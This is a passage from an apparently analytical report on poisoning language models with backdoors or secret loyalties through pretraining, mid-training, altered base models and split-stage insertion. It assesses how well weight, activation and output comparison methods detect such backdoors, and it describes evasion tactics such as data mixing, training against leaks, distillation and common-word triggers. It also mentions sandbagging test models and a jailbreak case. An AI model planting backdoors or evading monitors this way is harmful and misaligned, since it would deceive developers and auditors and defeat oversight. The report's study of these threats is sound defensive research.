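| What stays the same | Poisoned tokens | Documents of 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The main rate, 0.1% | 32 billion | 160 million |
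| The lowest rate, 0.0005% | 160 million | 800,000 |
| The amount used at the main rate | 100 million | 500,000 |
| The amount used at the lowest rate | 500,000 | 2,500 |

A state could easily produce 2,500 short documents. It could probably also generate 160 million with a language model, but getting that many into one company's training data unnoticed would be much harder than getting 2,500 in.

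The results of Souly and colleagues suggest that the absolute amount of poison matters more than its rate in the corpus. However, their largest corpus had 260 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of DeepSeek's, and the behaviors they planted were very simple. The main agent experiments can't settle the question because every model was trained on a corpus of the same size. A few extra runs used smaller corpora, but the results are too noisy to help. In one, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 50,000 poisoned documents reached 20.8 percent with the rare string. Models of the same size trained on ten times as many poisoned documents, in a corpus two and a half times as large, averaged 4.0 percent. The backdoor was weaker even though both the amount and the rate of poison were higher, which suggests that chance differences between runs were larger than the effect of either.

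### Getting planted text into the corpus

Every experiment so far assumes that the poisoned documents reach the training data. A disloyal manager, or an insider who can add files after filtering, can make sure of that, but an outsider cannot.

Zhang and colleagues argued that outsiders could poison 0.1 percent of a pretraining corpus through Wikipedia alone. They cited an estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text just before its regular public snapshots. Since Wikipedia made up 4.3 percent of the corpus they used, the altered text would be about 0.27 percent of the total. But in the more recent corpus for Olmo 3, Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067 percent of documents, so the same attack would alter about 0.004 percent. The comparison is rough because the first corpus share counts tokens and the second counts documents, but Wikipedia alone would no longer get an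 attacker close to the 0.1 percent used in most of these experiments.

The 0.067 percent figure comes from *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026), which examined a much larger target, the comment sections of ordinary websites. To avoid posting on real sites and harming them, the researchers took pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, and replaced real comments with planted text. They then ran the pages through the same kind of processing that produced Olmo 3's corpus.

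Their estimate multiplies three probabilities. About 3.4 percent of pages had comments. When software reduced those pages to plain text, 71.9 percent of the planted comments survived. Of the pages that got this far, 5.5 percent passed all the filters for format, language and quality. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the corpus is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 percent.

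To get 250 poisoned pages into the corpus, an attacker would have to try about 190,000. Graf and colleagues consider that feasible with automated commenting, and they compare the 250 pages to the 250 documents in an earlier experiment by Souly and colleagues. However, the planted comments averaged only 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens. Matching the 420,000 tokens in the earlier experiment would take about 8,400 surviving comments, and therefore attempts on more than six million pages. A program could skip the majority of pages that have no comment section, but the attacker would still have to post more than 200,000 comments.

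Other parts of the estimate could also be too high. It counts every page where the researchers detected comments, but they found that less than a quarter of such pages let people post without an account. A state could create accounts in bulk, but it would still face moderators and spam filters, which the simulation left out. The researchers also tested only one set of training-data filters, and DeepSeek or Alibaba may use stricter or looser ones.

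Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them, which can remove planted text. Graf and colleagues simulated this step with several kinds of poisoned text. Biased claims about a company survived in 65 percent of documents, but gibberish survived in only about 1 percent. Harmful answers survived in 70 percent of cases, while the trigger phrase meant to activate them survived in 7 percent. A backdoor needs both the trigger and the answer, so rewriting would stop most backdoors that depend on an odd string. An ordinary file path might survive better as a trigger, but they didn't test one.

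A developer who searches the corpus for suspicious phrases could still miss a backdoor. Bouaziz et al., in *Winter Soldier*, taught models a secret response to a secret prompt although neither appeared in the training data. The poison made up less than 0.005 percent of the tokens. The researchers designed the method to help dataset owners prove that someone had trained on their data, but a saboteur could use it to keep the trigger out of the corpus.

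Planted text that reaches the corpus may still have little effect on the chat model. Graf and colleagues trained models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters on text that favored one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. When 0.1 percent of the training data was poisoned, the smallest and largest base models both favored that company about 19 percentage points more often than clean models did. After fine-tuning on clean data, the difference fell to 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest.

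Fine-tuning removed more of the poison from larger models, but in the agent experiments, more of it survived in larger models. This may be because one behavior was a general preference and the other was a specific command tied to a trigger. The ranges of model size also barely overlap. Zhang and colleagues found larger models more vulnerable only to the attack that leaked private prompts. It would be premature to conclude from these results that models with hundreds of billions of parameters are especially easy or especially hard to poison.

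Graf and colleagues fine-tuned on general chat and safety data, which presumably contained little about Boeing and Airbus, but this still removed most of the preference. A planted behavior can apparently fade even when later training doesn't oppose it, so a saboteur can't rely on a behavior surviving just because post-training doesn't target it.

The only reported case of public text reaching a commercial model in this way is Pliny the Liberator's jailbreak of DeepSeek R1, which Banerjee and Aarne cite. 0din, a program that pays for reports of flaws in AI models, describes the case in its post *Poison in the Pipeline*. According to the post, the jailbreak prompt worked without a live internet connection, solely because DeepSeek had trained the model on Pliny's public repository of jailbreaks.

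If the model was offline, it can't have found the text with a search tool. That was Pliny's explanation for a similar jailbreak of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max. In The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, he says the model's search tool brought in instructions he had placed online months before. But the prompt might have worked on R1 even if the model had never seen the repository, as many jailbreaks do. To find out, someone would have to try it on a comparable model trained before the repository went online, or search DeepSeek's training data, which the company hasn't released. 0din also describes the contamination as happening in fine-tuning, so even a confirmed case might reveal little about pretraining. An unverified case like this is a poor basis for estimating how easily a state could do the same.

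### Aiming and testing the behavior

In the researchers' tests, the agent backdoor seldom activated without the rare string that triggers it. After post-training, the poisoned agents never produced the planted command on 300 standard terminal tasks. When the researchers removed the string from the test prompts, the command appeared in at most 0.06 percent of attempts. The poison also did not make the models less capable. At 4 billion parameters, the poisoned base models averaged 58.5 percent on standard benchmarks, and the clean one averaged 58.3 percent.

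But these tests left out some of the most likely mistakes. The researchers excluded requests to download or install software because they might activate the backdoor by themselves. The standard tasks also don't show what happens when a user asks for the same kind of setup but names a different company's path. In the experiments on secret loyalty, Lamerton and Roger reduced this sort of error by adding conversations that taught the model when not to act. A saboteur could plant similar counterexamples in pretraining data, but would have to guess which ones the model needed.

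Planting a backdoor early may make it more selective, though it also gives the backdoor more time to fade. When Souly and colleagues poisoned a model near the end of pretraining, phrases that merely resembled the trigger sometimes activated the backdoor too. More pretraining on clean data quickly corrected these false activations, while the response to the real trigger faded only slowly.

The more serious limit is that the successful backdoors in these experiments all produced simple behavior: gibberish, a change of language, copying the prompt, or one fixed command. The fixed command is still useful because the attacker can change the program it downloads, but it depends on a single server address, which a defender who found it could block everywhere. The researchers did not test commands that adapt to the situation or triggers more complex than a string, and they single out subtle flaws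 written into code as particularly worrying. Lamerton and Roger needed about 60,000 conversations to teach a flexible loyalty in post-training, where they controlled both the prompts and the answers. It is unknown how much pretraining text this would take, or whether any amount would be enough.

A saboteur also can't test many behaviors on the base model. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish and German because both are visible during pretraining. A base model often continues harmful text with more harmful text, whether or not the trigger is present, so a saboteur can measure a backdoor against safety training only after that training. Even when a test is possible, it can mislead. In the three runs of the 4-billion-parameter agent with the file path, Pass@32 ranged from 1.3 to 85 percent for the base model and from 88 to 97 percent after all post-training. A saboteur who tested only the weakest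 base model would have concluded that the attack had failed.

An insider could get around this by briefly applying supervised fine-tuning to an unfinished checkpoint and then trying the trigger. In the agent experiments, this fine-tuning took less than eight hours on eight processors and was enough to reveal the backdoor. A commercial model would need more, but the experience with Olmo 3 suggests that an extra trial of this size would hardly attract attention.

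Outsiders would have to rehearse on their own models. Pretraining the 4-billion-parameter model took 16 GPUs four and a half days, or about 1,700 GPU-hours, which would cost around $3,500 at the rental price DeepSeek assumed for V3. A state could afford hundreds of rehearsals. They would show which kind of document works best, but not how the target will turn out, because the real model is far larger and its corpus and post-training are secret. Even with a perfect copy of the training setup, results would vary widely by chance. With the same poison and different random seeds, Pass@32 for the file path at 1.7 billion parameters ranged from 24 to 84 percent. If the backdoor failed in the released model, the outsiders would have to wait for the next pretraining run to try again.

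## Mid-training, altered base models and insertion split across stages

A saboteur may be able to combine the control of post-training with the concealment of pretraining. Mid-training uses smaller, selected data and still comes before the published base model. A developer can also alter the base model before publishing it, or publish a checkpoint that isn't the chat model's real parent. Or a saboteur can split the insertion across stages, teaching the model some background early and leaving only a small, harmless-looking part for post-training.

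### Poisoning the mid-training data

Mid-training accounts for a few percent of a base model's training text. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a 744-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, gives 27 trillion tokens for pretraining and 28.5 trillion for the whole base model. That leaves about 1.5 trillion, or 5 percent, for mid-training. Olmo 3's two 100-billion-token mid-training stages come to about 3.5 percent. *DeepSeek-V4* describes mid-training in one sentence of its data section and doesn't give its size or mixture.

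Where developers do describe their mid-training data, much of it resembles post-training data. In the Olmo 3 mixture, Ettinger and colleagues included conversations first assembled to fine-tune an older chat model (1.1 percent of tokens) and a large collection of tasks phrased as instructions (5 percent). *MergeMix* (2026), a study of choosing mid-training mixtures, treats supervised fine-tuning data as a basic category alongside mathematics, code and web text. The mid-training data for *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a model for command-line work, uses a chat template, the fixed format that marks who is speaking. A saboteur could therefore write the trigger and response directly as a prompt and answer at this stage, in nearly the format the finished model will use.

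A dataset with a narrow purpose would not look out of place either. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes mid-training data designed to teach "specific, often niche behaviors and skills". New data made up 90 percent of the mixture, and Beam's developers used many other open models to rewrite it, solve its tasks and check its quality.

The same amount of poison would also be a larger share of the smaller mixture. The 100 million poisoned tokens in the main agent experiments would be 0.0003 percent of DeepSeek's corpus but 0.1 percent of a 100-billion-token mid-training mixture. An insider who added them there would match those experiments in both amount and share, so it would not matter which of the two an attack depends on. The poison would also be easier to find, since a random sample of 1,000 documents would contain about one poisoned document if all documents were of similar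 length.

The insider might not need to arrange a test. The Olmo 3 developers compared candidate mixtures by training models on them, putting those models through supervised fine-tuning, and measuring how well they did afterward. Anyone who knew the trigger could have tried it on those models. Outsiders are worse placed, because developers write or select most of this data themselves. An outsider would have to publish a dataset that the developer adopts, or corrupt one of the models that generate the data.

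Whether a backdoor planted at this stage would survive post-training is an open question, as *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* acknowledges. The available evidence is indirect. Souly and colleagues gave the same poisoned batches to three checkpoints of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, taken about a quarter, half and almost all of the way through pretraining. After four batches, the backdoor, which switched the model from English to German, worked well at all three checkpoints. Planting it late was no harder than planting it early, but this test included no post-training.

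In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well or badly, then measured how often the models chose the bad option in test scenarios. The base models changed most when the documents came late, either only in mid-training or in a short extra round after it. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO then weakened these effects without removing them. Models trained on documents about well-behaved AI throughout training chose the bad option 13.2 percent of the time, compared with 15.2 percent for models given about a tenth as much of this material, all in the extra round at the end.

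The results for documents about badly behaved AI matter more to a saboteur. The harm outlasted post-training when the researchers added these documents late, but spreading them through all of pretraining produced a chat model that behaved better than one that had never seen them. However, the researchers trained each version only once, and the post-training had no reinforcement learning.

Studies by large developers disagree about whether the effects of similar documents survive reinforcement learning. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) cites work at Anthropic in which the effects could persist, and work at OpenAI in which they tended to disappear during training for reasoning. All these studies tried to give a model a general character. Later training can probably correct a general character more easily than a backdoor whose trigger never appears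 during that training, because the character shows in the model's ordinary answers.

### Publishing an altered or mislabeled base

A developer could also train a clean base model, fine-tune it briefly on poisoned examples, and publish the result as the base. If it then built the chat model from that checkpoint, subtracting the base weights from the chat weights would cancel the planted change, as it would with poison in the web corpus. But here the saboteur would write the examples directly and could test the result the same day.

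The extra training would cost very little. Tice and colleagues' extra round used one billion tokens, half of them from synthetic documents. Their full run of about 550 billion tokens took roughly 20,000 GPU-hours, so at the same rate the extra round would take about 36 GPU-hours, or less than $100 at the rental price DeepSeek assumed for V3. For a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, the extra round would cost far more, but still a tiny fraction of the cost of pretraining. The backdoor would have to survive post-training. If it didn't, the developer could return to the base model and try again, but would have to repeat post-training.

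Altering both models after post-training would avoid this problem. Any change Δ that a developer adds equally to both drops out:

(W_chat + Δ) − (W_base + Δ) = W_chat − W_base

It is less certain that the added change would work in the chat model, because it came from training a different set of weights. For a harmless purpose, Baines and colleagues trained the base version of Google's Gemma 4 on new documents and added the resulting weight change to the public chat model. After further fine-tuning, the chat model's behavior reflected the documents, though less strongly than in models that had gone through the stages in the normal order. Nobody appears to have tried this with a backdoor.

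Publishing the wrong checkpoint adds unrelated differences that could hide the backdoor, though it doesn't make the backdoor cancel out. A developer could also pass it off as an honest mistake, because other models besides InternLM2 have several plausible bases. Zhipu, for example, changed GLM-5's attention mechanism (the part that relates words to one another) after mid-training and trained the model on another 20 billion tokens to adapt it. The checkpoint from before or after this step could reasonably be called the base.

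Intermediate checkpoints are the most direct way to expose an altered base model. An auditor can compare each checkpoint with the next and look for a change that the documented training doesn't explain. If the training data is public, as it is for Olmo 3, the auditor can also rerun a short stretch of training and check whether the resulting weights roughly match. A dishonest developer could alter the checkpoints too, so they are much stronger evidence if someone outside the company received copies, or at least checksums, during training.

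Even a complete series of checkpoints may not reach back far enough. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a small model whose base Meta trained to match the word probabilities of another of its models, Muse Spark. Every checkpoint of the small model could be genuine and still reveal nothing about a behavior it had picked up from Spark.

Without intermediate checkpoints, the auditor can still measure how far apart the base and chat models' weights are. Post-training usually changes the weights only slightly, so a chat model should be much closer to its real parent than to a separately trained base. This comparison would expose an unrelated checkpoint, but not a light alteration made before post-training or the same change made to both models.

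Auditors can seldom repeat the post-training to check whether the published base model leads to the published chat model. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) compares ways of giving a model new beliefs, starting from the base of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. The researchers didn't use the official chat model because they couldn't reproduce how Alibaba had made it, so they did their own instruction tuning on 200,000 public examples.

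Mid-training has made it normal for a base model to behave like an assistant, so this behavior is weak evidence that the developer altered the model. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models, describes four mid-training stages with conversations and instructions among the data. The resulting base model follows instructions about as well as fully post-trained models. A mismatch with the documentation would be better evidence, such as a base model that is fluent in the chat model's exact format although the developer reports no conversations in its training data. Even then, the documentation might just be incomplete.

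### Splitting the work between two stages

Pretraining text mainly gives a model knowledge. Knowledge about loyal agents does not make the model loyal, but it might make loyalty easier to teach later. Poisoned conversations normally have to establish whom the model should serve, what that person or state wants, and how a loyal agent would act. If the base model already had this background, post-training might only need to connect it to the model's own behavior, with fewer and less explicit examples.

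A large state would not have to plant basic facts about itself, because every web corpus is already full of them. It might add something rarer, such as a fictional character with the loyalties it wants the model to have, or accounts of agents reasoning through their work. Someone who checked the data would find fiction in the pretraining set and a few unremarkable conversations in the post-training set. Comparing the post-trained model with its base would show only the effect of the conversations. Developers also tend to fine-tune their safety filters from the same base, so the planted background might make the filters easier to corrupt too, but that is speculation.

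This argument rests partly on experiments by Betley and colleagues in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025). They fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless biographical details that fit Adolf Hitler, such as a liking for Wagner, none of which identified him on its own. The model adopted Hitler's persona and gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Harmless examples were enough because the model could already link the details to Hitler.

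The same work introduced inductive backdoors, in which a model infers both the trigger and the response from patterns in its training instead of memorizing them. The researchers trained a model on the kindly goals of the Terminator in the later films. When they told it the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the goals of the killer Terminator in that film. A reviewer who searched the fine-tuning data for the trigger or the harmful response would have found neither. The model had already learned about Hitler and the Terminator from ordinary text, so these experiments don't show that a saboteur could plant equally useful knowledge about an invented character.

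Baines and colleagues come closer to testing that. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. In mid-training, one model of about 110 billion parameters was trained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules, and another was trained on text about dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. After general instruction training, the researchers fine-tuned both on the same 8,192 examples, in which the cheapest crew was always the one the charter favored. In tests where the charter and the price conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90 percent of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time. The fine-tuning data was harmless and identical for both models, so the difference came from mid-training.

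This is the best evidence that insertion could be split across stages, but the effect was fragile. When the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favored price over the charter, the first model followed the charter in only 13 percent of cases. It still described and endorsed the charter as readily as before, so questioning the model would have misled a saboteur who was checking it. Company management could perhaps keep conflicting examples out of post-training, but someone who controlled only the earlier stage could not. As with a complete backdoor, the planted behavior is most at risk if ordinary post-training happens to cover it.

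Reinforcement learning weakened the effect too. In the grafted Gemma model, charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when supervised fine-tuning came next, but by only 8 when reinforcement learning without written reasoning came next. A version that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheapest crew.

Another result counts against the idea that the later examples can stay innocuous. The researchers fine-tuned models on examples that showed five of the charter's seven rules, then tested them on the other two, which had appeared only in mid-training. The 110-billion-parameter model followed those two rules 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a model that had not been trained on the charter. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the rate rose only from 26 to 37 percent. Both gains shrank when the researchers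 removed worked examples of the two rules from the mid-training documents and left only descriptions. If this holds for harmful behavior, a saboteur who wanted the behavior to appear reliably would have to demonstrate it somewhere in the data, where a reviewer could find it.

None of these models had a backdoor, because their motives applied to every assignment rather than only after a trigger. Their background documents were also concentrated and came shortly before fine-tuning, whereas an outsider's text would be scattered among trillions of tokens of web pages. The most useful experiment would plant the same conditional behavior in two models, only one of them trained on the background documents. It would measure how many post-training examples each model needed and how many of those examples a monitor flagged. Without that comparison, it is unknown how much splitting the work across stages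 would reduce the data a saboteur needs or the risk of detection.

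## How well comparison with the base finds behavior added in post-training

Comparison with the base is most likely to find a backdoor when a saboteur plants it in post-training, because the difference between the two models then includes the whole planted change. Researchers test comparison methods on model organisms, which are models they have given a known hidden behavior, and the best methods find the behavior in most of them. But few of the people who built these models tried to hide the behavior from a comparison, and some fairly easy changes to the training make it much harder to find. Almost nobody has measured how often the methods would wrongly flag a clean model.

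### Comparing outputs

Perplexity differencing, which three researchers published in May 2026, looks for text that a suspect model finds much more likely than a reference model does. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text x of T tokens it is

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1)) )

where p is the probability the model gave each token after seeing the ones before it. A perplexity of 5 means that the model was on average as unsure as if it had been choosing among five equally likely tokens.

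The auditor takes about 10,000 random openings, each three tokens long, from web text or code and lets the suspect model continue each one for up to 100 tokens. In one version the opening becomes the start of the model's reply to the message "Tell me anything." Both models then score every continuation, and the auditor sorts the continuations by

PPL_reference(x) − PPL_suspect(x)

and reads the top of the list. An ordinary sentence about the weather might have a perplexity of 5 in the suspect model and 6 in the reference, a difference of 1. A planted slogan might have perplexities of 2 and 50, and the difference of 48 would put it near the top. The auditor doesn't need the trigger, but the planted behavior has to slip out now and then after an unrelated opening.

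The researchers tested comparison with the base on 76 model organisms with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, including backdoored models, models with false beliefs and models trained to conceal a goal. For the vast majority, they found revealing continuations near the top of the list. When a backdoor's response was a fixed sentence, that sentence typically ranked first and appeared repeatedly, even though the researchers had never supplied the trigger. These results somewhat overstate how well the method would work for an auditor, because the researchers knew what to look for and counted the combination of openings and format that worked best for each model. An auditor would have to read several lists without knowing which one to trust.

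Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a blind test, *AuditBench*, from 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They made four versions for each behavior, teaching it through either documents that describe it or conversations that demonstrate it, then applying one of two kinds of training not to confess. An investigating agent, itself a language model, questions each version and succeeds if any of its ten final guesses is right.

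The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool that Sheshadri and colleagues tried, which had another model write varied passages for the suspect model to continue, raised the rate to 58 percent. With the perplexity rankings, the average was 73 percent, and most of the gain remained when the reference was an unrelated model.

That average probably overstates a saboteur's risk of being caught. The rankings exposed nearly all the models trained on documents, which make up half the benchmark. If the agent caught 95 percent of those, its rate on the models trained on conversations would be about 51 percent (2 × 73 − 95). A saboteur working in supervised fine-tuning would normally write conversations. The 14 behaviors also appear everywhere or in broad situations, such as any discussion of AI regulation, and none needs a secret phrase to trigger it.

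Perplexity differencing failed on two kinds of model that resemble what a state might want. One kind, from the UK's AI Security Institute, was sandbagging, meaning it deliberately did badly on certain tests. The ranking revealed a habit of using double negatives, which the institute had added as a distraction, but never the sandbagging. The other was a model that assumes its user is a woman. None of the top 100 continuations clearly revealed this assumption, and only a few of the top 200 did. Neither behavior has distinctive wording. A model that writes slightly weaker code for certain users would probably be just as hard to detect this way, because a flawed line of code isn't necessarily improbable under the base model.

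The researchers also ran the method in reverse, generating continuations with the reference model and ranking them to find those to which the suspect model assigned low probability. For the model loyal to Russia, the reversed ranking turned up several texts that mentioned the United States. An auditor could use it to look for things a model has learned to avoid, but this single example is limited evidence.

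### Comparing weights

A matrix of weight changes can be written as a sum of simple parts, ordered from the strongest to the weakest:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

When the signal entering the matrix resembles v₁, the change pushes the output in the direction u₁, and σ₁ sets how hard. The vectors u and v are the singular vectors of ΔW. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan propose that the first few directions correspond to what the model learned in fine-tuning. They take the top 20 from each of two matrices in every layer. Then they run ordinary conversations through the model and record the highest and lowest value of

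cos(a, uᵢ) = (a · uᵢ) / (|a| × |uᵢ|)

for each direction, where a is the model's activation at a given token. Any later conversation that falls outside one of these ranges raises an alarm.

The monitor flagged between 56 and 100 percent of the responses to triggered prompts across nine kinds of backdoor, all of which made a model comply with harmful requests. It flagged more than 98 percent for six of the nine. It did less well on models whose weights had all been fine-tuned than on models with a small trained add-on. The rates for the three fully fine-tuned kinds were 56, 73 and 99 percent, and these are more relevant because developers normally post-train all the weights.

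At most 1.04 percent of ordinary conversations set off a false alarm. Zhong and Raghunathan also show why this rate should fall with use. If conversations arrive in random order, the newest of n conversations has a chance of 1/n of setting a new high in any one direction, and the same chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about

2t / n

A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so guaranteeing a false-alarm rate below 1 percent takes about 256,000 conversations. Even a 1 percent rate is high for a busy service. With a million conversations a day, it would produce 10,000 false alarms, and if the trigger appeared in 100 of the million conversations, about one alarm in a hundred would be real.

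These detection rates also measure something narrower than the rates for perplexity differencing, since they only show how often the monitor detects a backdoor that somebody has triggered. The monitor can't find a backdoor if no conversation contains the trigger, as Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge. A ministry that already runs the chat model could use such a monitor, but an auditor who must decide whether to approve the model before deployment would learn little from it.

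A trigger made of ordinary words weakens the monitor further. One of the models with a small add-on had "2024" and "OpenAI" among its trigger words, and the monitor flagged only 67 percent of its triggered responses. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the low rate to the conversations they used to set the normal ranges, which often contained the same words. The monitor did much better with different trigger words. A state that chose a common political topic as its trigger would weaken the monitor in the same way without extra effort.

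Newer methods try to find planted behavior from the change in weights, without needing the trigger. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a 2026 workshop paper by Naphade and colleagues, describes one that keeps only the strongest direction of each ΔW, on the theory that fine-tuning concentrates a planted behavior there. On AuditBench, it did substantially better than earlier methods on models trained on documents, but hardly beat the baseline on models trained on conversations. A second method in the paper works from outputs, exaggerating the difference between the two models' token scores until words that the suspect model normally suppresses appear in its text. It performed about as well as the first.

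Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) report the best result on secret triggers in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. They made 4,760 versions of a model, each with a small weight change that made it keep bringing up one topic, such as basketball, but only when the prompt began with a particular code. They used 4,660 of these versions to train an add-on that makes a modified model answer the question "What topic were you trained on?", then tested it on the remaining 100.

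A judge scored the answers from 1 to 5 by how close they came to the real topic. Answers given with the add-on averaged 4.76, while the modified model's answers without it averaged 1.21. Guesses based on the modified model's answers to 20 ordinary questions averaged 1.38. The add-on still scored above 4.5 when the trigger was an invisible character, a kind of trigger that was not in its training data. So the weights can reveal a behavior that almost never shows in the outputs.

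An auditor would struggle to repeat this on a real chat model. The add-on works for only one base model and was trained on thousands of examples built the same way as the test cases. Each weight change also had the simplest possible form, a single term σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ per matrix. When Goel and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights instead, the add-on still did well on one 4-billion-parameter model but clearly worse on another. Every model in the test had a hidden topic, so the test didn't show whether the add-on can recognize a model without one.

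### Comparing activations

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues translate the average activation difference on ordinary text, δ̄, into words. They also add a multiple of δ̄ to the model's activations while it writes, which exaggerates what the model learned in fine-tuning. When they did this to a model trained on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks.

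An agent based on GPT-5 received the words and the exaggerated texts and could send five prompts to both models. It identified the general subject of the fine-tuning in 30 of 33 model organisms (91 percent). An agent without that material identified the subject in only 39 percent, even with 50 prompts. The first agent was less successful with details, scoring at least 4 out of 5 for only 30 percent of the models.

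None of the 33 models had a trigger. Twenty had learned false facts, six gave harmful advice, six played a word-guessing game and one expressed a fondness for cats. The 91 percent figure therefore measures how well the method finds the subject of narrow fine-tuning, and the method's success against backdoors could be quite different.

Minder and colleagues also explain the trace as a kind of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can improve its predictions a little by always treating baking-related text as more likely. To check this, they replaced the activations' component along δ̄ with the base model's values. All three models they tried then predicted their fine-tuning data worse, and two predicted ordinary text better. A saboteur can reduce the trace by making the training data more varied.

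### What a careful saboteur could change

Perplexity differencing relies on hidden behavior leaking out when the model continues random openings, and a saboteur can train against these leaks. Lamerton and Roger removed most misfires of their secret loyalty by adding conversations that taught the model when not to act. That alone would not be enough, because a behavior that slipped out after only one random opening in a thousand would still appear about ten times in a list of 10,000 continuations. But the saboteur has both models and can run the same public method before release, then train further until nothing suspicious ranks highly. The method's developers recommend this check to anyone who builds model organisms of covert behavior.

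Mixing in ordinary data is even simpler. Minder and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on 40,000 documents of false facts and added different amounts of general web text. With 4,000 added texts, the activation trace was much weaker. With 40,000, no agent averaged above 2 on a 5-point scale, where 2 means naming only the broad topic. One of the models also learned the false facts less well, so a saboteur who hides a behavior this way may also weaken it, but the effect was much smaller in the other two models.

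Kocher and colleagues reply in *Diff Mining* that comparing outputs still works on such mixtures. For each token v in the vocabulary, they subtract the base model's logit, the raw score that a model turns into a probability, from the fine-tuned model's:

Δ_v(x) = ℓ_v,chat(x) − ℓ_v,base(x)

They compute this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts, list the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position, and count how often each token appears across the 30,000 lists. The count can detect a word like "cake" if its score rises slightly almost everywhere, even if the word remains far too unlikely for the model ever to write it in a text about football. The method found more relevant tokens than the activation method at every mixture tested, up to two ordinary texts for each document of false facts, and an agent that used the tokens also scored higher.

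This reply is convincing for the mixtures in the experiment, but a real attack could mix its poisoned examples with far more ordinary data. The fine-tuning data that Sanderson and colleagues poisoned had about 271 ordinary examples for each poisoned one. The models in the mixing experiments had also learned facts that applied all the time, not only when a trigger was present. A backdoor may not raise the same tokens on ordinary text if its training data includes many examples of the model behaving normally without the trigger.

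Mixing unrelated data into the training is also a less dependable way to hide a behavior than Minder and colleagues suggested. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to have harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. One of their tests used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Adding an equal amount of unrelated data made the habit harder for the oracle to identify in two of eight comparisons and easier in two. It made little difference in the other four.

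Two other changes hid the habits better. In one, Szablewski and colleagues worked the habit into part of an open model's original preference-training data, as an insider might, and reran that stage. The oracle method identified the habit only 10.8 percent of the time, compared with an average of 41.1 percent across all the directly trained models. In the other, they trained a clean model of a different design on answers written by a model that already had the habit. The method identified the habit in these distilled models 16.3 percent of the time on average, and about 6 percent of the time when the model that wrote the answers had learned the habit through a separate round of preference training.

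The second result matters for developers that distill their chat models, as DeepSeek did with V4, because a backdoor that survived distillation could be harder to find than one a saboteur fine-tuned in directly. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the distilled model avoids the unnatural style of specially written training data because it learns from another model's ordinary answers. The evidence comes from models with about a billion parameters, and the ranking of training methods often changed with the habit and the model's design. Still, a success rate from one kind of model organism seems to be a poor guide to another, even when both misbehave equally often.

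A cruder trick is to reorder a model's internal dimensions, which leaves its behavior unchanged but makes ΔW meaningless. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that their method has this weakness, but add that the reordering would be easy to notice because the two sets of weights would look very far apart.

### Innocent differences

An auditor who compares a model with its base sees every change made in post-training, and few of these tests reproduce that. In AuditBench, the reference was the finished chat version of Llama, so the difference was almost entirely the planted behavior and the training to conceal it. In a comparison with the base, the auditor would have to find the same planted change among the effects of weeks of training in mathematics, coding, conversation and safety.

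Minder and colleagues tried the harder comparison on models that had learned false facts after normal post-training, comparing them with the original base instead of the clean chat model. The trace was weaker, but the agent did about as well as before on the five sets of false facts they tested. That is encouraging for cases where a saboteur adds the behavior in a separate final round of training with no other data mixed in, but less so for poison spread through the normal data. They also found that broad chat training leaves little or no readable trace, and poison that resembled the rest of the data would presumably leave one just as faint.

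Other methods pick up the effects of normal post-training, which the auditor then has to explain. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied theirs to three ordinary chat models, the most unusual conversations included many about marketing plans, prompts for the image generator Midjourney and, for Alibaba's Qwen, Chinese ideology. They could trace the first two to their source in OLMo, because its training data is public. Perplexity differencing also brought up Chinese legal and political language when its developers compared a Qwen3-4B chat model with its base, and an auditor could not trace such a finding to its source without the training data.

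Some differences come from the form of the training data and have little to do with its content. Kocher and colleagues developed a version of their method that groups tokens whose scores tend to rise together, which could help an auditor separate several changes. On a model trained on false facts about baking and computer code, one group was about baking, another was about code, and a third consisted almost entirely of capitalized word fragments from the headings in the training documents.

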